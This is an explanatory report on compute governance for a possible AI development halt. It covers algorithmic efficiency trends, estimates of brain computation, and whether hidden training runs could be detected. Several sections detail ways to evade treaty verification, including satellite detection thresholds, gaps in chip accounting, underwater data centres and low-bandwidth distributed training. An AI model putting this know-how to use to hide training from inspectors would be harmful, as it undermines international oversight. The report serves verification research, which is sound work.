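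Loss and broad measures of capability have not started improving faster at the same time. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier began to rise almost twice as fast in the spring of 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. Techkoll reports that when the loss dropped in 2026, the broad capability indices showed no matching change in trend. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which could raise test scores while loss stays flat. For now, the loss data are good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI is improving again after a long standstill, but they give little support for any particular yearly rate.

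### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss curve and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. The article also states that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this count includes post-training, according to backslashN.

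Nesov, an outsider, had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 FLOP, but now thinks that several of them took less than 10^26. Doing 10^26 FLOP in a year would require about 3,200 H100 chips at full speed, and perhaps two or three times as many in practice. A ban with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, well inside the range that treaty proposals have suggested, would have allowed most of the Claude models that came out this year.

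Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its released models, however. The company says that the models under 10^26 include some that advanced the frontier, but it hasn't said which. Nesov observes that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, having used more, and thinks that Opus 5.5 probably did too. The statement also leaves out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in a Chinese technology publication, points out three of these at the end of Anthropic's charts, dated August, September and November. The last is well ahead of anything on sale, and the disclosure does not cover its compute.

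A FLOP count for one model can understate the computation needed to create it. If a company builds a model on top of an earlier one, or trains it on the answers of a larger one, the count may leave out the computation used for the other model. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have been developed from Mythos 5 in one of these ways. A FLOP count can also overstate the minimum computation needed for a given ability. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would minimize the training computation for the same quality, because a small model costs less to run for millions of customers. Someone who wanted the same ability but had few users could skip some of that training.

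Compute still matters despite the disclosure, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The final training run comes after a long series of experiments, and a company whose final run uses 10^26 FLOP may have used far more than that to work out what to run.

### How long a hundredfold fall takes

Suppose the compute needed for some fixed ability falls by the same factor, g, every year. If the ability costs C₀ now, then after t years it costs

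C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Rearranging this gives the time for the computing needed to fall from C₀ to C, t = ln(C₀/C) / ln g. If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP now, the requirement must fall a hundredfold to reach 10^24. This takes 4.605/1.099, or about 4.2 years, at g = 3, and 4.605/1.792, or about 2.6 years, at g = 6. The run would then need 32 H100s for a year instead of 3,200, again at full speed.

Cheaper chips add little to the effect of better algorithms. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and operations per dollar rise by 30%, the dollar cost falls by a factor of 7.8 a year, and a hundredfold fall takes 2.2 years instead of the 2.6 it would take with better algorithms alone. So most of the worry about cheap training is about algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking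 an agreement.

The formula is reliable only if g stays constant. It sets no lower limit on the compute needed, so it eventually gives absurd answers. The human brain offers some evidence about where the fall might end. The rate could rise if AI takes over more of the research, or drop if the easy gains run out. These problems are modest over two or three years. The formula also assumes that a method which saves compute for the largest developers saves just as much for someone with a hundredth of their chips, and this assumption needs the most scrutiny.

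### Do the savings reach small training runs?

Many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts designs, which might save about 10% of the computing at 10^20 FLOP but make a run four times as efficient at 10^25. A company that measures the gain on its largest run will correctly report a fourfold improvement, but a small developer who adopts the same design will gain almost nothing.

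Davidson also describes how a company probably calculates its yearly figure. Suppose it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, and reports a gain of a little over threefold. If it had tried the 2026 methods at the 2025 size, the gain might have been only 2.5-fold. Davidson concludes that this distortion is small, because companies measure every few months and the size of their runs changes little in between. That is reasonable for Davidson's question of whether AI could improve itself rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. But a hidden project would use a hundredth of the computing or less, and small discrepancies at each step down in scale could add up.

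Experiments on small models find slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

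Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and took estimates for others from the literature, but together these explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run.

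The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly factor g | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs, pretraining only | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| The 2024 estimate, text prediction | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 9 | 2.1 |

The top row probably makes the fall look too slow. Patel and Han used only public methods and left out post-training, where much of the recent progress has been. A run of 10^24 FLOP is also 100,000 times larger than theirs, so it can benefit from many designs that don't help at 10^19. The bottom rows, however, assume that savings are the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test. Three to five years seems a better estimate than two for how long it will take before someone can reproduce a 2026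 frontier model with a hundredth of the compute, but it could be much too high or too low.

How much small developers gain may also depend on the kind of improvement. Patel and Han think that careful data selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad data, while better designs mattered mainly because they made enormous training runs possible. If so, a good public data set would help a small project more than a leaked description of how to keep 100,000 chips working together. They also note that the supply of human text is limited and that nobody outside the companies knows how far artificial text can replace it. If it can't, an important source of the savings would run out, though they see no particular sign of this.

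### Copying an ability and reaching a new one

Reaching an ability for the first time takes more resources than reaching it again. The first developer spends some of them on ideas that fail, while a follower knows the ability can be reached, and often roughly how. A follower with access to the finished model can also train a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the computing used in the final training run doesn't include what was used to train the larger model. Their sixfold rate therefore applies to developers who train without distillation, and those who can use it may reach the same ability sooner.

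But distillation transfers abilities from an existing "teacher" model, so it offers much less help in building a model better than the world's best. A halt would leave existing models available as teachers and, if it held, prevent better ones from being built.

The compute used to train leading models, meanwhile, has been rising. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of these models rose by 0.55 a year, with about 0.30 of that coming from better methods. By their formula, the remaining 0.25 required roughly 4.5 times as much training compute each year. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some companies have needed smaller increases, though their compute use has kept growing. Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic has postponed to January will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. Most of this year's Claude models used less than a fifteenth of that.

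Both trends can hold at once, and they affect a small developer in opposite ways. At these rates, a laboratory that had a hundredth of the leader's compute and could not buy more would have about a 450th a year later, even though its own best model would have improved a great deal. While the leaders keep adding compute, the falling compute requirement does not bring such a laboratory any closer to them. If they stopped, it would start to catch up, and could match their last model in about 2.6 years at g = 6 or 4.2 years at g = 3.

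## What does the human brain show about how little power intelligence needs?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a small laptop uses. Some people argue from this that intelligence cannot need a data centre, and that somebody will eventually train a human-level AI on hardware too small to find. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how much computing a brain does and how soon anyone will work out how it learns.

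### Twenty watts or a tenth of one

Estimates of the power needed for thinking range from 0.1 to 20 watts because they count different things. *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy. Keeping a 20-watt brain alive therefore takes a body that uses about 100 watts. In infants, the brain uses close to half of the body's energy.

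The brain takes in its 20 watts as glucose. Its cells use the glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers signals between neurons, and lose part of the energy as heat. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, tried to separate the energy spent on computing from the rest. Their later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computing in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.1 watts of ATP. Sending signals over long distances takes another 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. An estimate that thought takes "a few watts" therefore covers only part of the power the brain needs.

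The brain's 20 watts is the fair figure to compare with a chip's rated power, because both include the energy used to move data. An H100 draws about a kilowatt once cooling is included, or fifty times as much as a brain. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids much of this traffic because its synapses, the connections between neurons, both store information and compute with it.

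### How much computing a brain does

Neurons don't do arithmetic, so nobody can directly measure a brain's speed in FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asked what speed would be enough for a computer to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts.

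The method he relies on most counts signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a signal, or spike, passes through each of them between once a second and once every ten seconds. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce what each one does, then

(10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

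Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. One method starts with the computing that machines use to do part of the work of a brain region, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. He treats the result as weak evidence that the range is not much too low. Another method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most about 7×10^21 erasures a second, which gives a rough ceiling on how much computing a brain could do.

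Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's abilities, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He estimated how much computing would be enough, so the same abilities might be possible with less.

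At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain is about as fast as one H100. If a person takes 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to become an expert, their brain does 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP in that time. That equals the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty and is a hundredth of 10^26 FLOP, a level most of this year's Claude models stayed below. The total varies widely across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's speed.

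| Speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | H100s with the same speed | Power they draw, compared with a brain | Computing in 32 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | half | 10^22 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 50 times | 10^24 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 5,000 times | 10^26 |

If the lowest figure is right, today's chips already compute more efficiently than the brain does. If the highest is right, an expert's brain has done about as much computing as it takes to train a frontier model. The brain's power use of 20 watts is well established, but we can't infer from it which row is correct, and the FLOP count matters more than the wattage to a ban that relies on a compute threshold.

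The fiftyfold difference in power would matter little to an inspector who is looking for a small city's worth of electricity. On the middle estimate, the 32 H100s that can do a lifetime's computing in a year would draw about 32 kilowatts, already far less than a data centre. Chips as efficient as the brain would reduce this to 640 watts. Software has been the obstacle rather than raw speed. Carlsmith notes that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, could do about 4×10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, which is more than the top of his range.

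### Simulating, running and training a mind

The brain shows that the laws of physics allow intelligence to run on far less power than a data centre uses. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need more energy than civilisation can supply, but does not claim that it is impossible in principle. The brain is not the limit of efficiency either, since Levy and Calvert calculate that neurons fall short of the ideal energy efficiency by a factor of 10^8. But none of this shows engineers how to build a machine that needs so little power, or when they will manage it.

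Copying the brain neuron by neuron has so far taken too much power to be practical. *AHaH Computing* (2014) describes an IBM simulation of a cortex the size of a cat's, which used 147,456 processors. Scaling it up to a human cortex running in real time would have taken over 7 gigawatts, some 350 million times the power of a brain. That figure is a poor guide to how much power human abilities need, because imitating a device in every detail takes far more computation than doing the same job. Language models, for example, write essays and prove theorems without imitating any neurons. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, while rougher imitations had played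 the same games on 25-megahertz machines.

Carlsmith's figures are also for running a mind, and in machine learning, training usually takes far more computing. He mentions an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. People seem to be different. Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much of the brain's computing as one year of that engineer's work. Others, extrapolating from language models, have put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no great explanation for the difference, but he thinks there is probably some truth in the suggestion that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and that evolution settled for much less because early humans died long before that.

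A 20-watt brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours of energy in 32 years. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model much weaker than today's, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023).

But a baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Each animal's life was in effect one trial of a brain design, and the figure of 10^24 FLOP excludes all those trials. If developers had to repeat them, the brain would not be evidence that advanced AI can be built with little computing. They probably don't have to repeat many, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, and only a fraction of them have to do with the brain. So evolution can have passed on a way of learning, some basic drives and a rough wiring plan, but not much knowledge. And if one laboratory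 found an equivalent and published it, nobody else would have to search for it. The scale of evolution's search is a reason to expect the discovery to take a long time, but it would not protect a ban once the discovery was published.

Prior knowledge still explains much of the human learning that looks effortless. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed a simple video game so that ladders, monsters and keys no longer looked like what they were. People had finished the normal game in under two minutes, but the changed version took them more than 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. The experiment doesn't separate what players inherited from what they learned in childhood, and only the inherited part is missing from the 10^24 figure.

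### Byrnes's argument for training on a few chips

In *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence), Byrnes (2025) thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI, which learns the way the brain does, eventually will. His main evidence is the cortex, some 100 million repeating units that he regards as one general learning method. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people used it, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet.

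His 2023 essay estimates the hardware needed by starting from Carlsmith's calculation, but with a lower count of spikes and one operation per spike. He then allows for a further reduction by a factor of perhaps 100, because programmers would write the brain's method directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons, though he admits he doesn't justify this factor. He treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, which is about the speed of an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. He gives a 75% chance that one such PC could run a human-level AI at human speed.

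Byrnes also expects training to take little computing, a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2×10^22. At the speed he quotes, a single gaming card would need more than seven years. But he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which at full speed would finish in about three weeks.

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and knowing where all the giant data centres are would help governments only a little. They would have to restrict the research itself, which at present consists of academics testing ideas on toy models and publishing the results. Byrnes thinks this is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models help these academics,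 who can say that they don't like language models either. He expects little warning. After the new method first does something impressive, he thinks superintelligence will take at most 30 person-years of further work and no more than about two years.

However, Byrnes guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away. Even if he is right, a halt based on data centres could work for several years, and it would stop development of the language models that most other people are worried about. His argument is therefore a strong objection to a halt that controls only chips and is meant to last decades, but a weak objection to a short one.

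### How good is the estimate?

A gaming card may have too little memory, whatever its speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which would fit on the card. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which is too much for the card, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is supposed to have memorised some 9,000 books. He also reports Jacob Cannell's objection that training would take about 1,000 graphics processors because of memory. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay noted that graphics cards reach their advertised FLOP/s only when they multiply dense grids of numbers, while the brain's activity is sparse, with most synapses silent at any moment.

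*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* gives the most detailed reply. A child of 12 has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions. The essay argues that the brain gets by on so little data because it uses a lot of computing on each piece, so the gap does not show that the brain's way of learning needs far less computing. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, some 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, and larger networks learn more from each example. Most known ways to learn from less data also use more computing. For example, a system can build a model of its surroundings and practise inside it, which reduces the real experience it needs but requires a great many imagined attempts. The essay therefore concludes that anyone is unlikely to train a human-level AI with less than a thousand times the computing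 of today's best consumer card, and that governing compute will stay relevant. This conclusion is much less certain for running a finished model, which might well fit on such a card.

In the comments, Byrnes replies that he relies mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and that the small amount of data was never his main reason. He also estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and observes that people born blind are just as clever as everyone else. This is a good answer to anyone who attributes human intelligence to plentiful sights and sounds. But it doesn't make his estimate of the brain's computing more reliable, because that still rests on the unexplained factor of 100 and on a range that Carlsmith calls back-of-the-envelope.

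Even the critic's figure should not reassure governments much. A thousand cards of the kind Byrnes describes have about the same nominal speed as 83 H100s, which would cost about $2.5 million. The essay gives this figure as a minimum, and the real requirement could be far higher. But if it were close to the minimum, inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss the hardware.

### Is a new method near?

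Nobody knows how to build what Byrnes describes, though people have been trying for decades. One objection is that someone would have found a much better method by now if it existed. Byrnes replies that an idea can be simple once you see it and still be very hard to find. People were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework for it. That is a fair point, but he also expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, and never become researchers, which looks less plausible. Anthropic's agents have already gone beyond that by designing every experiment in one safety study themselves. If such agents keep improving, they may find a brain-like learning method sooner than he thinks, or they may equally well reach superintelligence without one.

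Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), estimates the wait for a major new AI method with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted T years a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. The rule uses only the date of the last breakthrough, and Alexander thinks the true wait is probably shorter because the number of researchers has grown so fast and AI can now help them. The result overlaps with Byrnes's 5 to 25 years, but Alexander's estimate covers any major new method, and most of these would not make training a thousand times cheaper.

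In a long reply to Byrnes's essay, a critic argues that the first versions of the new method would be crude. They might need a thousand times the computing a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, and developers would run them on the largest clusters available, perhaps combined with language models. The critic therefore expects somebody to automate much of AI research on a far bigger machine well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes doesn't see what would hold the method back at that stage. He thinks that once researchers understand the brain in outline, some 100,000 existing papers on its details would let them fill in the rest quickly. The history of language models favours the critic, who points out that their core design can be explained in 30 pages, yet it took years of work to get from that design to the present models.

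At the middle estimate of 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, a thousand lifetimes take 10^27 FLOP. No ban proposal that gives a threshold sets it higher than that, so a halt would prevent the large, wasteful runs that would normally show whether a new method works. A halt would also give people who wanted to keep improving AI a strong reason to look for methods that need only a few chips. Alexander expects the big laboratories to ignore new methods as long as making language models larger still works, and a halt would make it illegal to build larger ones.

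## Could a large training run be hidden?

Whether inspectors could find a hidden training run depends on its size. A frontier model still takes thousands of chips, which need buildings and power and give off heat. If someone discovered a way to train a powerful model on ten chips, no search could find the run, but nobody has. Detection also depends on whether all the chips must be in one place, and developers are learning to spread a single run over many sites.

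### What gives a data centre away

An AI data centre runs day and night. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and an electricity company's records would show almost the same load at midnight as at noon, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Other sites also have steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* lists smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors can use electricity records to find sites worth checking, but they cannot tell from the records alone which ones are AI data centres.

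Cooling equipment is more distinctive. A site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove 10 megawatts of heat, and analysts can see these from above. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, so analysts can look for cooling on a scale that few buildings that small need. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

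Purchases and staff also leave traces, such as building permits, sales records, company accounts and job changes. These often show who has chips but not where the chips are, and a smaller project leaves fewer traces.

Satellites can observe a suspected country without its cooperation, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and electricity records have to come from its utilities. A government that was cheating could refuse both, though refusing would look suspicious. Sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, but only if someone places them near the site, so they help to confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country. Internet traffic reveals little, because the huge flow of data between chips during training stays on the site's internal network.

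### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten examine these signs for sites of several sizes. The table also shows how much training each site could do in a year if its chips ran at a third of full speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Training in a year | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10^26 FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
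| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10^25 FLOP | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10^24 FLOP | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

They conclude that inspectors could still detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, but that detection becomes much harder below that size, partly because there are more places to check. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and inspectors could conceivably visit them all. At 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity.

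A site of 10,000 H100s, the smallest that satellites find reliably, could do about 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is about five times what it took to train GPT-4, and Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Such a site is therefore big enough to train a model close to the frontier.

The 10-megawatt threshold rests largely on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that detects data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to support a firm conclusion, since a program that could find half of all small data centres would miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could be anywhere in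 that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the result comes from one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Even a program with a high success rate will sometimes mistake an ordinary building for a data centre, which is also a problem when searching a whole country. If a country had a million buildings of roughly the right size and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out a thousand buildings. That is a lot of work, but feasible for a motivated government.

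The bigger problem is that nobody was trying to hide the data centres in Clymer's sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state did try, nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even 100,000, although they expect the larger one to be difficult to conceal. They don't give a probability for either, and they describe deliberate concealment as under-investigated. This gap is serious because a government that broke a treaty would surely try to hide the breach.

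Even if monitoring can't rule out a hidden training run, it may still be likely to find one. Suppose satellites, electricity records and informants each had a 50% chance of exposing a site. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5%. The true figure would be lower, because a state careful enough to defeat one method has probably thought about the others. But even a far lower chance of being caught might deter a government that expected severe consequences.

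### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Inspectors can also try to trace where all the chips went. Epoch AI's count, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, puts the world total at about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

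Epoch has located the buildings for 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, but it looked only for the largest sites and had only public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. Under an agreement, governments could order the known owners to declare where their chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because a single actor would have to hold every missing chip to reach it.

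The count helps less when the known owner, or the government behind it, is cheating. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be less than 1% of those attributed to China, so inspectors would need a count accurate to within 1% to notice that they were missing from China's declaration. A cluster of 100,000 would be about 9%, which is much easier to spot. Better tracking of chips from the factory onwards would reduce the error in the count, and smuggling would increase it.

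### Data centres under the sea

People have suggested that a state might put a secret data centre on the seabed, because sea water would cool the chips and hide the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a model there without anyone noticing.

Small underwater data centres already exist, and the Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial ones. From 2018 to 2020 Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The cylinder used 240 kilowatts, while 100,000 H100s and their equipment would need 150 to 200 megawatts. That would take 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, and no independently verified underwater capsule has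 used as much as 2 megawatts.

Power and cooling would be manageable for an underwater data center, since submarine cables already carry much larger loads. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the problem by unplugging a network part and plugging it back in, but a ship would have to lift an underwater capsule before anyone could reach the part. The owner would need a lot of spare equipment and would have to accept long delays.

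Once such a site was running, inspectors would have trouble detecting it. Thirty metres of water would hide it from satellites, and natural variation in sea temperature would usually mask the heat. An underwater microphone might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but inspectors would generally have to place it in the suspect country's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms produce a similar hum. Inspectors would have a much better chance during construction. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site requires. These ships normally broadcast their positions. Building the capsules also takes skills similar to those needed to design and build full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do.

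One gap in this argument is that a cable laid before an agreement began might not have attracted attention. Even so, Teague and colleagues judge that cheating would be much harder with an underwater site than with a hidden site on land. The repair problem makes their judgement convincing, which suggests that intelligence agencies should spend most of their effort on land.

### Training one model at many sites

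A single training run can be spread across more than one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a workshop paper, reports that large companies are learning to train models across their own distant data centres, and that groups of volunteers and small firms are training models together over the internet.

Large companies use dedicated fibre-optic cables to connect the sites that share a training run. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several neighbouring data centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a far larger example, in which 23 sites in the eastern United States share a 10-gigawatt training run. Exchanging data over 4,800 kilometres of fibre would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and the network would add less than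 1% to construction costs. This would help a company that can't get enough electricity in one place, but it would do little to hide the run, because each site would use 300 megawatts or more and be easy to find by satellite.

Small sites on ordinary internet connections are harder to use. In normal training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on a share of the text. After every step, the groups pool their corrections so that all the copies stay identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. The run would need 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

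In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this problem called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, then sends only the total change in that copy. The sites average their changes, apply the average to the shared model and begin again. If they train for 500 steps between exchanges, they send a five-hundredth as much data as they would if they exchanged after every step, and the model ends up only slightly worse.

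Later projects also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the internet up to March 2026. Each site divides its total change, a long list of numbers, into blocks of 4,096. It sends only the 64 largest numbers from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. At the normal 32 bits per number, a block takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. The compressed version takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times less. The site adds what it left out to the next change, so most of that information is sent later.

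### How far distributed training has got

The Covenant-72B project trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging data, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained in 2024.

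Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The run therefore used about

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 200 times larger than the one that trained Covenant-72B. On MMLU, a test with exam questions from many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

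Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* has since extended distributed pretraining to a hundred billion parameters. Macrocosmos points out that the eight chips each Covenant participant needed cost about $50 an hour, a price that excludes almost everyone. Every participant in a run like Covenant-72B also has to hold the whole model in memory, so the participant with the least memory limits the model's size.

Developers can use consumer hardware for training if they split the model into pieces. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages. Each machine held one stage and passed its results to a machine holding the next. In 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained the model on 500 billion tokens, although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. They processed 63% as much text as data-centre H100s with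 the same nominal computing power would have. By the same formula, the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighteenth of Covenant-72B's total.

Google has tried an intermediate arrangement, using several data centres with fairly fast connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo developed for this. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and the model was as good as one trained at a single site.

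Figures such as 94.5% count only the time that chips spend waiting. They leave out a second loss, which arises because the copies drift apart while the sites train alone, and averaging them wastes some of what they have learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run over n sites needs

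1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much computing as a run at one site. That makes about 1.8 times for 20 sites and 6 times for 10,000. Nobody has tested the rule with anything like 10,000 sites, and Epoch itself calls the extrapolation naive.

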